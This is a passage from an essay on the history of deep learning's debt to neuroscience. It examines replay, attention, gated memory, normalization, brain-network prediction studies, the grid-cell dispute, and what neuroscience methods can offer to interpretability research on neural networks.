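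The details don't match closely either. The hippocampus replays sequences in order and at high speed, while the Atari agent draws single steps at random to break up their order. Lin's reversed sequences are a closer match. In 2006 David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that a rat's hippocampus replays a run in reverse just after the rat finishes it. Lin had no such finding to copy, so the resemblance looks like convergence, and experience replay was credited to biology only afterward. The 1995 theory also owed something to artificial networks, since it was meant to explain how a brain avoids the catastrophic forgetting that occurs when a network learns one task after another.

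Neuroscience may have had more influence on later refinements of replay. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) describes an agent that replays important steps more often. This agent beat one with uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. Hassabis and colleagues compare this method with the hippocampus, which seems to favour events that led to reward. But the agent ranks steps by the size of their TD error, so a bad surprise counts as much as a good one. Mnih and colleagues had also already suggested such a scheme in 2013, based on a 1993 algorithm.

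Episodic control supports their thesis better. In 2007 the theoretical neuroscientists Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan argued that an animal with little experience of a place does best to repeat whatever action worked before in a similar situation. In 2016 Charles Blundell and colleagues at DeepMind built an agent that stores the best return it has received for each action in each game state, and estimates the value of a new state from the most similar stored states. As the theory predicted, the agent's advantage was greatest early in learning.

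### Attention

Attention began as a fix for a problem in machine translation. In the usual design of 2014, one network compressed the source sentence into a fixed-length vector, and a second network, the decoder, wrote the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck. They let the decoder return to the source sentence for each new word, give every position a weight and take the weighted average. They call this a "(soft-)search" in their abstract, which does not use the word "attention".

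In a later account that Turing Post quotes, Dzmitry Bahdanau said the idea was "sort of inspired" by translation exercises in middle school, where a pupil's gaze moves back and forth between the two texts. He called the system RNNSearch. Yoshua Bengio added the term "attention" in one of the final passes over the paper.

In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, in *Attention Is All You Need*, built a whole network around this operation and named it the transformer. They wanted to remove recurrence, which forces a network to process words one after another and so makes poor use of parallel hardware. Their references are to work on machine learning and language processing, not to neuroscience. In their version, the network multiplies each token's vector by three learned sets of weights to get a query, a key and a value, terms that recall a database lookup. Stacking these as the rows of three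 matrices gives

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose "bat" attends to two earlier tokens, $d_k$ is 4, and the query for "bat" has a dot product of 4 with the key for "baseball" and 0 with the key for "the". Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The output for "bat" is 0.88 times the value of "baseball" plus 0.12 times the value of "the". Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that the slopes of softmax almost vanish.

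Hassabis and colleagues instead say that neuroscientists' work on how attention can turn inward to the contents of memory inspired work in AI, with translation among the successes. Bahdanau's recollection doesn't support this account of the mechanism, which is a weighted average with learned weights. Watching one's own eyes during a school exercise might count as psychology, very broadly defined, but it involves no research finding.

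The link between transformer attention and the brain was drawn after the fact, and the resemblance is weak. In psychology, attention usually has limited capacity, so concentrating on one thing leaves less for the rest. A transformer's attention weights add up to 1, so raising one lowers others, but the network has to compute a score for every permitted pair of tokens before it can give any of them a low weight. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

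The review has a stronger case in a separate line of work on images. Hugo Larochelle and Hinton in 2010, and a DeepMind team in 2014, built networks that look at a picture through a series of glimpses and choose where to look next. Each glimpse is sharp in the centre and coarse at the edges, like human vision. This saves computation, and the sharp centre is a specific feature taken from biology. But today's language models descend from the translation system.

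### Gated memory and residual connections

Before transformers, most language networks were recurrent, which means that they read a text one step at a time and feed their own activations back in as input. Training them over long texts was difficult, because error signals shrink over many steps just as they do across many sigmoid layers. With a slope of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, only about 0.00003 of the signal is left. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in a diploma thesis in 1991, and in 1997 he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a solution, long short-term memory (LSTM). In its later standard form, a memory cell $c$ changes according to

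$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is new content and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$, which the network computes from its input, lie between 0 and 1. When $f_t$ is 1 and $i_t$ is 0, the cell keeps its content unchanged. The direct slope from one step to the next is then exactly 1, so the error signal survives. The 1997 version had no $f_t$ and always kept the old content.

Hassabis and colleagues discuss LSTM under working memory, the brain's temporary store for information in use, but they claim only that it has "close parallels" with earlier recurrent networks that drew on neuroscience. Some of those networks came from people studying the mind, such as Jeffrey Elman, who built one to model how people process language. LSTM's memory cell, however, came from a calculation about gradients, and the psychological term "short-term memory" was applied to it afterwards.

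Residual connections solve a similar problem across layers instead of time steps. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one even on its own training images, so overfitting couldn't be the cause. In principle the deeper network should do no worse, because its extra layers could simply copy their input. They made copying the default by having each block compute a change and add it to what came in:

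$$y = x + F(x)$$

The slope of $y$ is 1 plus the slope of $F$, so an error signal can pass back easily through many blocks. Kaiming He and colleagues cited precedents in image retrieval, in numerical methods for differential equations, and in highway networks, which had adapted LSTM's gates to deep networks. The design borrowed nothing from neuroscience. In 2016, after the method had already succeeded, Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio argued that residual networks resemble recurrent processing in the visual cortex, which is a claim of convergence.

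### Layer normalization

AlexNet's normalization disappeared from later networks, but transformers depend on another kind. Jimmy Lei Ba, Jamie Ryan Kiros and Hinton introduced layer normalization in 2016. It takes all the activations in one layer for one token, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{x}_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma} + b_i$$

"Layer Normalization" adapted batch normalization to make training faster. Batch normalization, introduced in 2015, computes the mean and variance over a batch of training examples, so it works poorly with small batches and recurrent networks. The gains $g_i$ and biases $b_i$ in the new method are learned.

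Neuroscientists have a similar-looking formula. In the 1990s David Heeger proposed that a cell in the visual cortex divides its input by the pooled activity of its neighbours, and later work has found this divisive normalization in many parts of the brain. A simplified version is

$$R_i = \frac{x_i}{c + \sum_j x_j}$$

with a constant $c$. The two formulas treat overall strength differently. Given inputs of 2, 4 and 6, layer normalization with gains of 1 and no biases returns −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and it returns the same numbers for 20, 40 and 60. With $c$ at 6, the cortical formula gives 0.11, 0.22 and 0.33 for the weak inputs and 0.16, 0.32 and 0.48 for the strong ones. A visual cell can therefore still signal that a scene has become brighter or higher in contrast, up to a limit, while layer normalization removes that information. It also produces negative values, unlike a firing rate.

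A few months after layer normalization appeared, Mengye Ren and colleagues described a common framework for batch, layer and divisive normalization, and tested variants that borrowed from the cortical version. Layer normalization is mathematically related to divisive normalization, but the biological interpretation came afterward. Many current language models use RMSNorm, a simpler form that Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich introduced in 2019. It divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. This is closer to Heeger's formula, but they dropped the subtraction to save computation.

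### Elastic weight consolidation

The review's example for continual learning stands up better. A network that learns task A and then task B tends to overwrite the weights that A needs. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published elastic weight consolidation in 2017 to prevent this. While the network learns task B, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

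where $L_B$ is the error on task B, $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after task A, and $F_i$ estimates how much the network's answers on A depend on that weight. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters. The second term acts like a set of springs, stiffer for the more important weights. Suppose A left a weight at 0 and B, with an error of ½(θ − 1)², would move it to 1. If $\lambda F_i$ is 9, the weight settles at 0.1. If $\lambda F_i$ is 0.1, it moves almost all the way, to 0.91.

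Hassabis and colleagues connect this to imaging studies of dendritic spines, the small bumps on a nerve cell where many synapses sit. Learning a task enlarges some spines, and they stay enlarged for months while the animal learns other things. When experimenters reversed the enlargement, the animals forgot the task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite this earlier research in their introduction and call their method analogous to it. Hassabis and Kumaran also helped invent the method, so in the review they are describing their own motives.

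The formula can also be derived from Bayesian statistics alone, by treating what the network learned from A as the starting assumption for B. The idea of making important connections harder to change came from neuroscience, while the measure of importance came from statistics. The method is therefore loosely inspired by neuroscience, though the link is much better documented than in most cases. It has had little effect on large language models. When developers train an existing model on new material, they more often mix in some of the old data, which is a form of replay.

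### The parts of a current language model

Some components of language models are not popularly linked to the brain, but they should be included when judging how much neuroscience shaped deep learning. Training a model to predict the next word goes back to information theory. In 1948 Claude Shannon produced imitation English by choosing each letter or word according to how often it followed the ones before it. The main obstacle to doing this well is the "curse of dimensionality" (Gundersen, 2025, *A History of Large Language Models*). With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word sequences, so almost any long sequence is new to the model.

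Word vectors helped because a model can apply what it learns about one word to words with similar vectors. Word vectors do have a link to the study of the mind. The parallel distributed processing group represented concepts as patterns over many units, as in Rumelhart and colleagues' family-tree network. Bengio's team cited Hinton's work on such representations when they built a neural language model in the early 2000s.

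The feed-forward layers have moved further from biology. Many current models replace rectified linear units with gated units called SwiGLU, which pass one weighted sum through a smooth function and multiply the result by a second weighted sum. Noam Shazeer, who proposed them for transformers in 2020, reported that they improved results but did not explain why.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and computation increase. This gave companies a reason to spend heavily on larger models. The size of the human brain may have encouraged some researchers to build larger models, but the curves came from measurements of artificial networks.

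| Part | Date | Main source field | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that sum weighted inputs | 1943 | Neurobiology, simplified into logic | Direct borrowing |
| Training by backpropagation | 1970–1986 | Numerical analysis, control engineering | No borrowing |
| Next-token prediction | 1948 | Information theory | No borrowing |
| Splitting text into tokens by byte-pair encoding | 1994 | Data compression | No borrowing |
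| Token vectors | 1986 | Cognitive psychology, statistics | Loose inspiration |
| Attention | 2014–2017 | Machine translation | After-the-fact label |
| Gated feed-forward units (SwiGLU) | 2020 | Engineering, by trial | No borrowing |
| Residual connections | 2015 | Engineering | No borrowing |
| Layer normalization and RMSNorm | 2016–2019 | Statistics, engineering | After-the-fact label |
| Scale | 2020 | Computing hardware, measurements of networks | No borrowing |
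| Reinforcement learning after pretraining | 1980s onwards | Psychology, control theory, statistics | Loose inspiration, or direct borrowing from psychology where a critic computes TD errors |

### Has the influence declined?

The dates in the table suggest that it has. The one part that came directly from neurobiology is from 1943, and psychology's contributions go back to the 1980s or earlier. Everything engineers have added since 2014 came from engineering, mathematics or statistics. Zador and colleagues' concession on this point and a similar one by Hassabis and colleagues are especially credible because both groups were arguing for more exchange between the fields.

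The review's four examples do little to change this conclusion. The original papers give evidence that glimpses, episodic control and elastic weight consolidation drew on neuroscience, but none of these is a standard part of today's language models. They give no such evidence for experience replay, LSTM or the attention used in translation, all of which had far more effect on practice.

However, the table lists only the parts of one successful design. Researchers kept borrowing ideas from neuroscience through the 2010s, but many of the resulting methods lost out to simpler ones that improved more with extra computation. Neuroscience may therefore have lost less influence over what researchers try than over what they keep. Developers also keep some details of the most capable models secret, so they could have borrowed from neuroscience recently without outsiders knowing.

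Publication counts don't settle how much neuroscience shaped deep learning. *Deep Learning in Science* tracks how deep learning spread into other sciences. If more neuroscientists now use neural networks, that shows AI's influence on neuroscience, not the reverse. A better study would count references to neuroscience in machine learning papers, but even this could mislead. It would count the 2015 Atari paper as a case of influence because that paper cites research on the hippocampus, although the 2013 paper had used replay without any such citation. It would also miss Hinton's first degree, in experimental psychology, which may have shaped the problems he chose to work on.

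## Whether a shared origin supports transfer

People sometimes point to deep learning's history as a reason to expect neuroscience's methods to work on networks. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Deep learning descends from neuroscience.
2. Descent has made networks and brains alike in the ways that matter for studying them.
3. Methods and findings that work on brains should therefore work on networks.

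Some parts of deep learning came from neuroscience, such as the weighted-sum unit and the small receptive fields of convolutional networks, but most parts of a language model did not. Even if engineers had copied every part from the brain, this shared origin would support transfer only if the copying had made models and brains similar in the right ways.

### What designers pass on

Engineers choose a network's units, connections and learning rule, but they don't choose the trained weights, which are what interpretability researchers mostly want to explain. Suppose an engineer trains one copy of a convolutional network on handwritten digits and another on photographs of dogs. Hubel and Wiesel's work influenced the design of both copies equally, but only the second is likely to contain units that respond to snouts. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework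 for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, warn researchers not to confuse the operations that form during training with the components that engineers programmed beforehand. They add that similar architectures, data or learning rules may lead different models to form the same operations, so the design still has some influence on what training produces.

In biology, homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor, and analogy is similarity that arises because separate lineages faced similar pressures. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs, because both animals inherited the same arm bones from a four-limbed ancestor, but analogous as wings, because flight evolved separately in each group. Someone who knows a bird's wing can therefore predict the bones in a bat's wing, but would be wrong to expect feathers.

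The terms "homology" and "analogy" apply only loosely to neural networks, which didn't descend from brains but were designed by engineers who copied published findings. The terms still separate two claims that the argument from history conflates. The small receptive fields of a convolutional network are something like a homology with the visual cortex. Any similarity between what its trained filters detect and what cortical neurons detect can only be an analogy, since nobody copied the filters.

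Even brain areas with a shared evolutionary origin may function differently. Tree shrews are close relatives of primates, and both have a second visual area called V2. In primates, the early layers of AlexNet best explain the activity of early visual areas. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* reports recordings from 602 cells in the shrews' V2, whose activity was best explained by AlexNet's last two convolutional layers. If two related mammals can use the same area differently, an architecture borrowed from the brain is weak evidence about what a trained network does.

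### Similar problems, similar solutions

Convergence is a better argument for transfer than shared origin. Brains and networks often have to solve the same problem, such as recognising objects in the same visual world. If the problem has few good solutions, both may end up with the same one, whether or not one inspired the other. Researchers can also check this argument one feature at a time.

Edge detectors are the clearest example of successful transfer. After training, many of the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer respond to edges at a particular angle, much as Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells do, and others respond to colours. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained similar filters without labels or a convolutional network. Their algorithm had to reconstruct patches of natural photographs while keeping as few elements active as possible. Edges are common in photographs, and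 one edge detector can account for many pixels, which helps explain why such different systems develop edge detectors.

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reports that the same features recur in differently designed vision networks. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, he calls this "universality" and says some of the low-level features mirror results from neuroscience. A physiologist therefore has good reason to look for orientation-selective units early in a vision network. This doesn't help much with a language model, because text has no visual edges to detect.

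### Predicting activity in the visual cortex

In deeper layers, nobody knows in advance which features to look for, so neuroscientists usually compare a whole layer with a brain area. They show an animal a set of images, record its neurons, and give the same images to the network. They then predict each neuron's response $y$ from the layer's activations $a_i$:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i \beta_i\, a_i$$

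The weights $\beta_i$ come from fitting the formula to some of the images. The score measures how well the predictions match the responses to the remaining images, usually with a correction for noise in the recordings.

Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues made the method famous in 2014. They trained a convolutional network to recognise objects and compared it with recordings from two stages of the macaque visual cortex, the intermediate area V4 and the later inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The network's top layer accounted for about half of the explainable variation in IT responses, and the layer below it best matched V4. Networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to predict IT better. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) reported the same tendency in a comparison of 37 vision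 models with IT in humans and monkeys.

Later studies found the same pattern. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, the first half of the network's layers predicted V4 better than the second half did, and the second half predicted IT better. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* reports a similar match for V1, the primary visual cortex. The fifth of 16 layers in the network VGG-19 predicted V1 best, explaining 51.6% of the explainable variance, compared with 31% for the first layer.

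An untrained network can help show whether this likeness is inherited, because it has whatever its designers borrowed from neuroscience but hasn't learned anything yet. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks that shared an architecture but were trained on different tasks. In most of the trained networks, V4 matched a later layer than V1 did. In the untrained network, both areas matched the same layer, so the architecture alone did not produce this order. Training on some tasks, such as finding vanishing points, did not produce it either.

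Gershman cites a 2021 study in which models of early visual areas did only slightly better than an untrained one. Perhaps the borrowed architecture accounts for much of the likeness in early vision. But a regression might be able to find something useful in almost any large collection of activations, which would make the scores weaker evidence of likeness than they seem.

### Why a high score can mislead

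Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made this kind of objection in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). Most prediction studies use a fixed set of images and don't vary them to test why a prediction succeeds. A network can then predict a neuron's responses from a property that merely accompanies the one the neuron responds to. In ordinary photographs, for instance, things shaped like elephants also have elephant skin. Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated shape from texture in 2019 with images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly classified these images by shape, but networks trained on ImageNet mostly used texture. Such a network could still predict a shape-selective neuron's responses well if it were tested only on images where shape and texture go together.

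Vilas and colleagues take up the proposal by Bowers's group to use severe tests, which would very probably expose a claim if it were false. Some comparisons come closer to this standard. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design images that would drive activity at chosen sites in V4 beyond its natural range, and the images did so when monkeys saw them. This is less likely to happen by chance than a correlation on ordinary photographs. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) extended the approach to changes in IT after monkeys learned to recognise objects.

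*Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components* used magnetic recordings of brain activity to compare a deep network with a list of labels that people had given to the images, such as "furry" and "ear". The network better explained the lower-level visual responses, but the labels better explained the higher-level ones. The case for convergence in vision is therefore good for lower-level processing but weaker for higher-level processing.

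### Language models and the brain

Similar comparisons exist for language. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) used brain scans of seven people listening to autobiographical stories. The researchers fitted the prediction formula for each voxel (a small block of brain tissue) on nine stories and tested it on another. Because the scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind neural activity, they included copies of the model's activations delayed by up to about eight seconds.

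*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predict such recordings in Mandarin, English and French, across many brain regions. If brains and models were alike because both predict upcoming words, the layers' scores for predicting the recordings should have tracked how unexpected each word was. They did not, nor did they track how far the layers compress information. The team suggests that the scores may mostly reflect stable word meanings, which any system that handles language well would have to represent in some form.

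Language models may also appear to predict brain activity for duller reasons. Brain signals change slowly, so neighbouring moments look alike. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) shows that if researchers scatter neighbouring moments between the fitting data and the test data, a feature that records only closeness in time can beat a language model. With a stricter split, sentence length and the position of words or sentences accounted for an untrained model's apparent predictive success. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) therefore reserves the word "alignment" for results that survive strict controls, reproduce the pattern of similarities between one brain and another, and point to a particular mechanism.

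In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained one version of BERT, a 2018 language model, to match brain recordings less well, and another to keep its match. On recordings of people reading *Harry Potter*, the first version's match dropped significantly for six participants, but the two versions did not differ significantly at language modelling. At least for this model and this measure, predicting text did not require the brain-like part of the model's activations. This weakens the idea that predicting text forces brains and language models towards the same solution.

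Another result supports some real likeness between models and brains. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compared families of six specialised models with six brain systems, measuring how well each model predicted activity inside a system relative to activity outside it. The specialists aligned better with the systems for their own domains. A general overlap in word meanings would not produce that pattern, although a specialist's better modelling of its domain's vocabulary might.

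The other result concerns individual units. Rotating a layer's axes replaces every unit with a mixture of units while preserving all the information in the layer. If single units had no special connection to the brain, rotation would not change how well the best-matching unit predicts a voxel. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, with a drop in all 12 models both times. The effect is consistent, but a correlation of 0.071 corresponds to about 0.5% of the variation in a voxel's response, so nobody could use it to work out what a given unit does.

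### Grid cells, a disputed convergence

The most contested claim of convergence concerns navigation. A place cell in a rat's hippocampus typically fires when the rat is in one spot. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Neuroscientists think grid cells support path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room.

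Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a recurrent network at DeepMind to track its position in a simulated square arena. The network received speeds and directions and had to activate the right simulated place cells. After 15 seconds of movement, its position estimate was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm before training. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units had grid-like activity. When the team retrained the network 100 times, the average share was 23%. The grid-like units fell into three groups with different grid spacings, each about 1.5 times the previous one, a ratio within the range found in rodents. An agent built on this network took shortcuts through mazes, and silencing its most grid-like units harmed its navigation more than silencing others. DeepMind told the public that the grid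 units had "spontaneously emerged".

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how spontaneously such results arise. They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, using the settings of several earlier papers and variations on them. Most networks learned the task, with errors under 10 cm. Few developed anything like a grid, even though the team counted a network as a possible success if just one unit passed the threshold.

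What mattered was the form in which the network had to report its position. Grids did not appear when the targets were map coordinates or simulated place cells whose activity simply fades with distance. They did appear when each simulated place cell had a ring of inhibition around its centre, which real place cells lack. A one-dimensional version shows why. Take a bump of height $\alpha_E$ and width $\sigma_E$, and subtract a wider bump of height $\alpha_I$ and width $\sigma_I$. Up to a constant, the amount of each spatial frequency $k$ in the result is

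$$F(k) = \alpha_E\,\sigma_E\, e^{-\sigma_E^2 k^2/2} - \alpha_I\,\sigma_I\, e^{-\sigma_I^2 k^2/2}$$

Without the subtraction, $F$ is largest at $k = 0$, which corresponds to a flat pattern. With the subtraction, and with heights of 1 and 0.25 and widths of 1 and 2, $F$ is largest at about $k = 0.68$, a wave that repeats every 9.2 units. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing to 18.5. The network tends to learn the strongest frequency in its targets, so the programmer's choice of target largely determines whether a lattice can form and its spacing.

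Even suitable targets often failed to produce grids. In one search of 1,086 runs within the range where the theory allowed grids, only one run did better than the standard recipe, and two runs that differed from that run only in their random starting point did poorly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells several firing fields each, with varied sizes, as in real place cells, the networks still tracked position but formed no grids.

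This doesn't directly refute Banino and colleagues, because their network used plain bumps together with dropout, and they had reported that the grids vanished without dropout or a similar constraint. Ben Sorscher and colleagues criticized the 2018 paper more directly, arguing that its units were no more grid-like than smoothed noise. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

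Dorrell and Whittington (2026) are more optimistic in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a review of two decades of work. They find that networks robustly form grids if they have to integrate paths, encode position precisely, and respect biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates. On this view, path integration is necessary but not sufficient.

The review also reports that standard trained networks track position differently from the leading model of the brain's circuit. In that model, grid cells update position with the help of cells that combine a grid pattern with a direction of movement. In the trained networks, units with striped activity update position, and the network can track its position without its grid units. A researcher who found the grid pattern and assumed the brain's mechanism would be wrong about how the network solves the task.

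The dispute also affects how to interpret the similarity scores. Some of these networks predicted recordings from mice almost as well as other mice did, despite having few grid units. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that networks with more varied activity score higher because they give the regression more patterns to combine, though they call their evidence preliminary. They expect convergence mainly in the abstract variables that a task requires, because a large population can represent the same variable through many patterns of single-unit activity. Language models train without a brain's limits on energy or firing rates, so there is little reason to expect them to match a brain unit by unit.

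### An argument that needs no likeness

A third argument does not depend on whether brains and networks resemble each other. Patrick Mineault and colleagues write in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) that neuroscience and interpretability both study complex systems built for performance rather than transparency, whose millions or billions of parts transform their inputs in baffling ways. Neuroscientists have spent decades developing tools for studying such systems and learning how those tools mislead. Interpretability researchers already use some of these tools. Keller and Eisenmann observe that linear probes are essentially the same as a method for decoding brain scans, and that representational similarity analysis also began with brain recordings.

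Vilas and colleagues are more interested in neuroscience's mistakes. They complain that interpretability studies often find a part that affects some behaviour and call this an explanation, without saying what the part does. Cognitive neuroscientists had the same habit. They had long known which brain circuits were involved in speech, but understood them better only once they had a theory of the steps speech requires.

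Their remedy builds on the idea of explaining a system at several levels. David Marr and Tomaso Poggio set out four levels in 1976, and Marr reduced them to three in his book *Vision* (1982), using a cash register as an example. The computational level describes what the machine does and why. It adds, because addition is the right way to combine prices. The algorithmic level describes how it adds, which might be digit by digit from right to left, with carrying. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out these steps, such as gears or chips, which may be entirely different in two registers that use the same algorithm.

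Vilas and colleagues apply the levels to a language model that completes "The capital of France is". They add a fourth level, between algorithm and implementation, for the basic operations available to the system. They credit this level to the 1976 paper and to later work by David Poeppel, a member of their team.

| Level | Question | A possible answer for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the model do, and why? | Given a subject and a relation, it returns the matching attribute, because users want true answers |
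| Algorithmic | In what steps? | Raise the scores of things linked to France, raise the scores of capitals, combine the scores and take the highest |
| Basic operations | With what building blocks? | Pairs of keys and values, where a key detects a pattern and its value supplies linked information |
| Implementation | In which parts of the network? | Feed-forward or attention layers |

Suppose a model chooses an answer by adding points, where "France" adds 2 points each to "Paris" and "euro", and "capital" adds 1 point each to "Paris" and "Rome". "Paris" gets the highest total, with 3. This proposal makes predictions at several levels, so an experiment can prove it wrong in several ways. Finding an influential layer is a much weaker result. Vilas and colleagues cite a study in which researchers located the layers that carried a fact, but the location was a poor guide to where they could edit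 it.

Interpretability researchers can also take specific warnings about experiments from neuroscience. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a study by Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues on the side effects of silencing brain circuits. When the team suddenly silenced certain areas in rats and songbirds, the animals performed a learned skill badly. But animals that had permanently lost the same areas could perform the skill after recovering. The sudden change had disturbed other circuits, so the poor performance did not show that the skill depended on the silenced areas. Researchers could draw the same mistaken conclusion about a neural network, because removing one part can give later layers activations unlike any they received in training.

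These lessons carry over without any shared origin or similar mechanism, so this is the most secure of the three arguments. But it justifies less, because it gives researchers a reason to borrow neuroscience's experimental designs and precautions, not to expect findings about brains to hold in a network. Some of the advice also isn't specific to neuroscience. The severe test comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, and Marr and Poggio published their levels as a memo of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. And neuroscience has not yet explained the brain, so a method's long use there doesn't prove that it works. Vilas and colleagues themselves repeat the verdict that attempts to explain the mind by mapping its wiring "overpromised and underdelivered".

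### What full access makes unnecessary

Transferring methods directly from brains to networks is wasteful because researchers can measure networks much more completely. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, so the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity. In an earlier note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah disclaims much knowledge of neuroscience but lists practical advantages that interpretability researchers should exploit "as ruthlessly as possible". Several of these advantages make standard brain methods unnecessary.

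| What researchers can do with a network | Brain methods they no longer need | What is still hard |
|---|---|---|
| Record every unit, without noise, for any number of inputs | Sampling a few cells; averaging repeated trials | Choosing informative inputs |
| Read every connection and its weight | Tracing fibres; guessing connections from correlated firing | Seeing what the weights do together |
| Construct an input that excites a unit strongly | Trying stimuli by hand, as Hubel and Wiesel did | Knowing whether the unit has other roles |
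| Switch off or set any unit exactly | Drugs, surgery and light-controlled cells | Interpreting the effect |
| Reload the identical model | Matching cells between animals | Finding out whether other models work the same way |

Olah also lists weight sharing as an advantage, because it leaves fewer distinct units to study. Human V1 has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1, an image network, have only about 1,000 distinct units, few enough to study one by one. Studying networks also has a moral advantage because it doesn't require experiments on animals, though Olah thinks people should consider whether networks might one day deserve moral concern too.

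Not all of this holds for today's language models. They reuse their weights at every position in a text, but GPT-3, from 2020, already had about 4.7 million units in its feed-forward layers. Constructing an ideal input is harder with text, because words can't be changed in small steps as pixels can. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of their leading models, so outside researchers can't reload them. These researchers have to study open models and hope that the results generalise, much as biologists do with mice.

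Most of what a neuroscientist could still contribute is in the right-hand column of the table. Experience in designing experiments and interpreting the results of damage is still useful here, but techniques for getting data out of a brain are of little use.

Olah asked neuroscientists for that kind of help in a keynote at Cosyne 2026, a computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon. The organisers did not post the talk online, at Olah's request, so this account relies on one attendee's blog post, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), which was written partly from notes. As the attendee recalls it, Olah gave two reasons. The first was that brains and language models both have neurons, and language models are easier to study, so if researchers can't understand them they probably can't understand the brain either. The second was that the audience had two to three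 years to influence how AI turns out.

The attendee accepted both reasons and noted that brains and artificial networks are both hard to understand because they spread information over many neurons. But the shared word "neuron" adds little to the case, for the same reasons that a shared origin adds little. The comparison of difficulty is more persuasive, because failing to understand artificial networks despite complete access to them would be a bad sign for neuroscience, which has much less access to brains.

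The attendee disagreed about the audience, arguing in the post that most scientists who want to understand intelligent systems of any kind have moved to AI, and that those who remain in neuroscience want to understand animals and brains. The attendee, who remained more interested in the intelligence of worms, reports that the talk did not go over well and that the audience applauded a hostile question.

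## Recording and disabling single neurons

Neuroscientists study single neurons mainly by recording them to find out what makes them fire, as Hubel and Wiesel did, or by silencing them to see what the animal can no longer do. Interpretability researchers now apply both methods to the units of artificial networks. Either method can give a clear but wrong result, as two neuroscientists showed with a machine that engineers understand completely.

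### A test on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, as if it were a brain. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon and mapped its 3,510 transistors, the switches that do the computing. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate the chip starting up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and record every transistor.

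For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Damage to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one, while the rest made no difference. Each transistor helps to carry out some simple function, such as adding two bits, that any program might use, so it would be wrong to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". They doubt that the results would hold for other games, and think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

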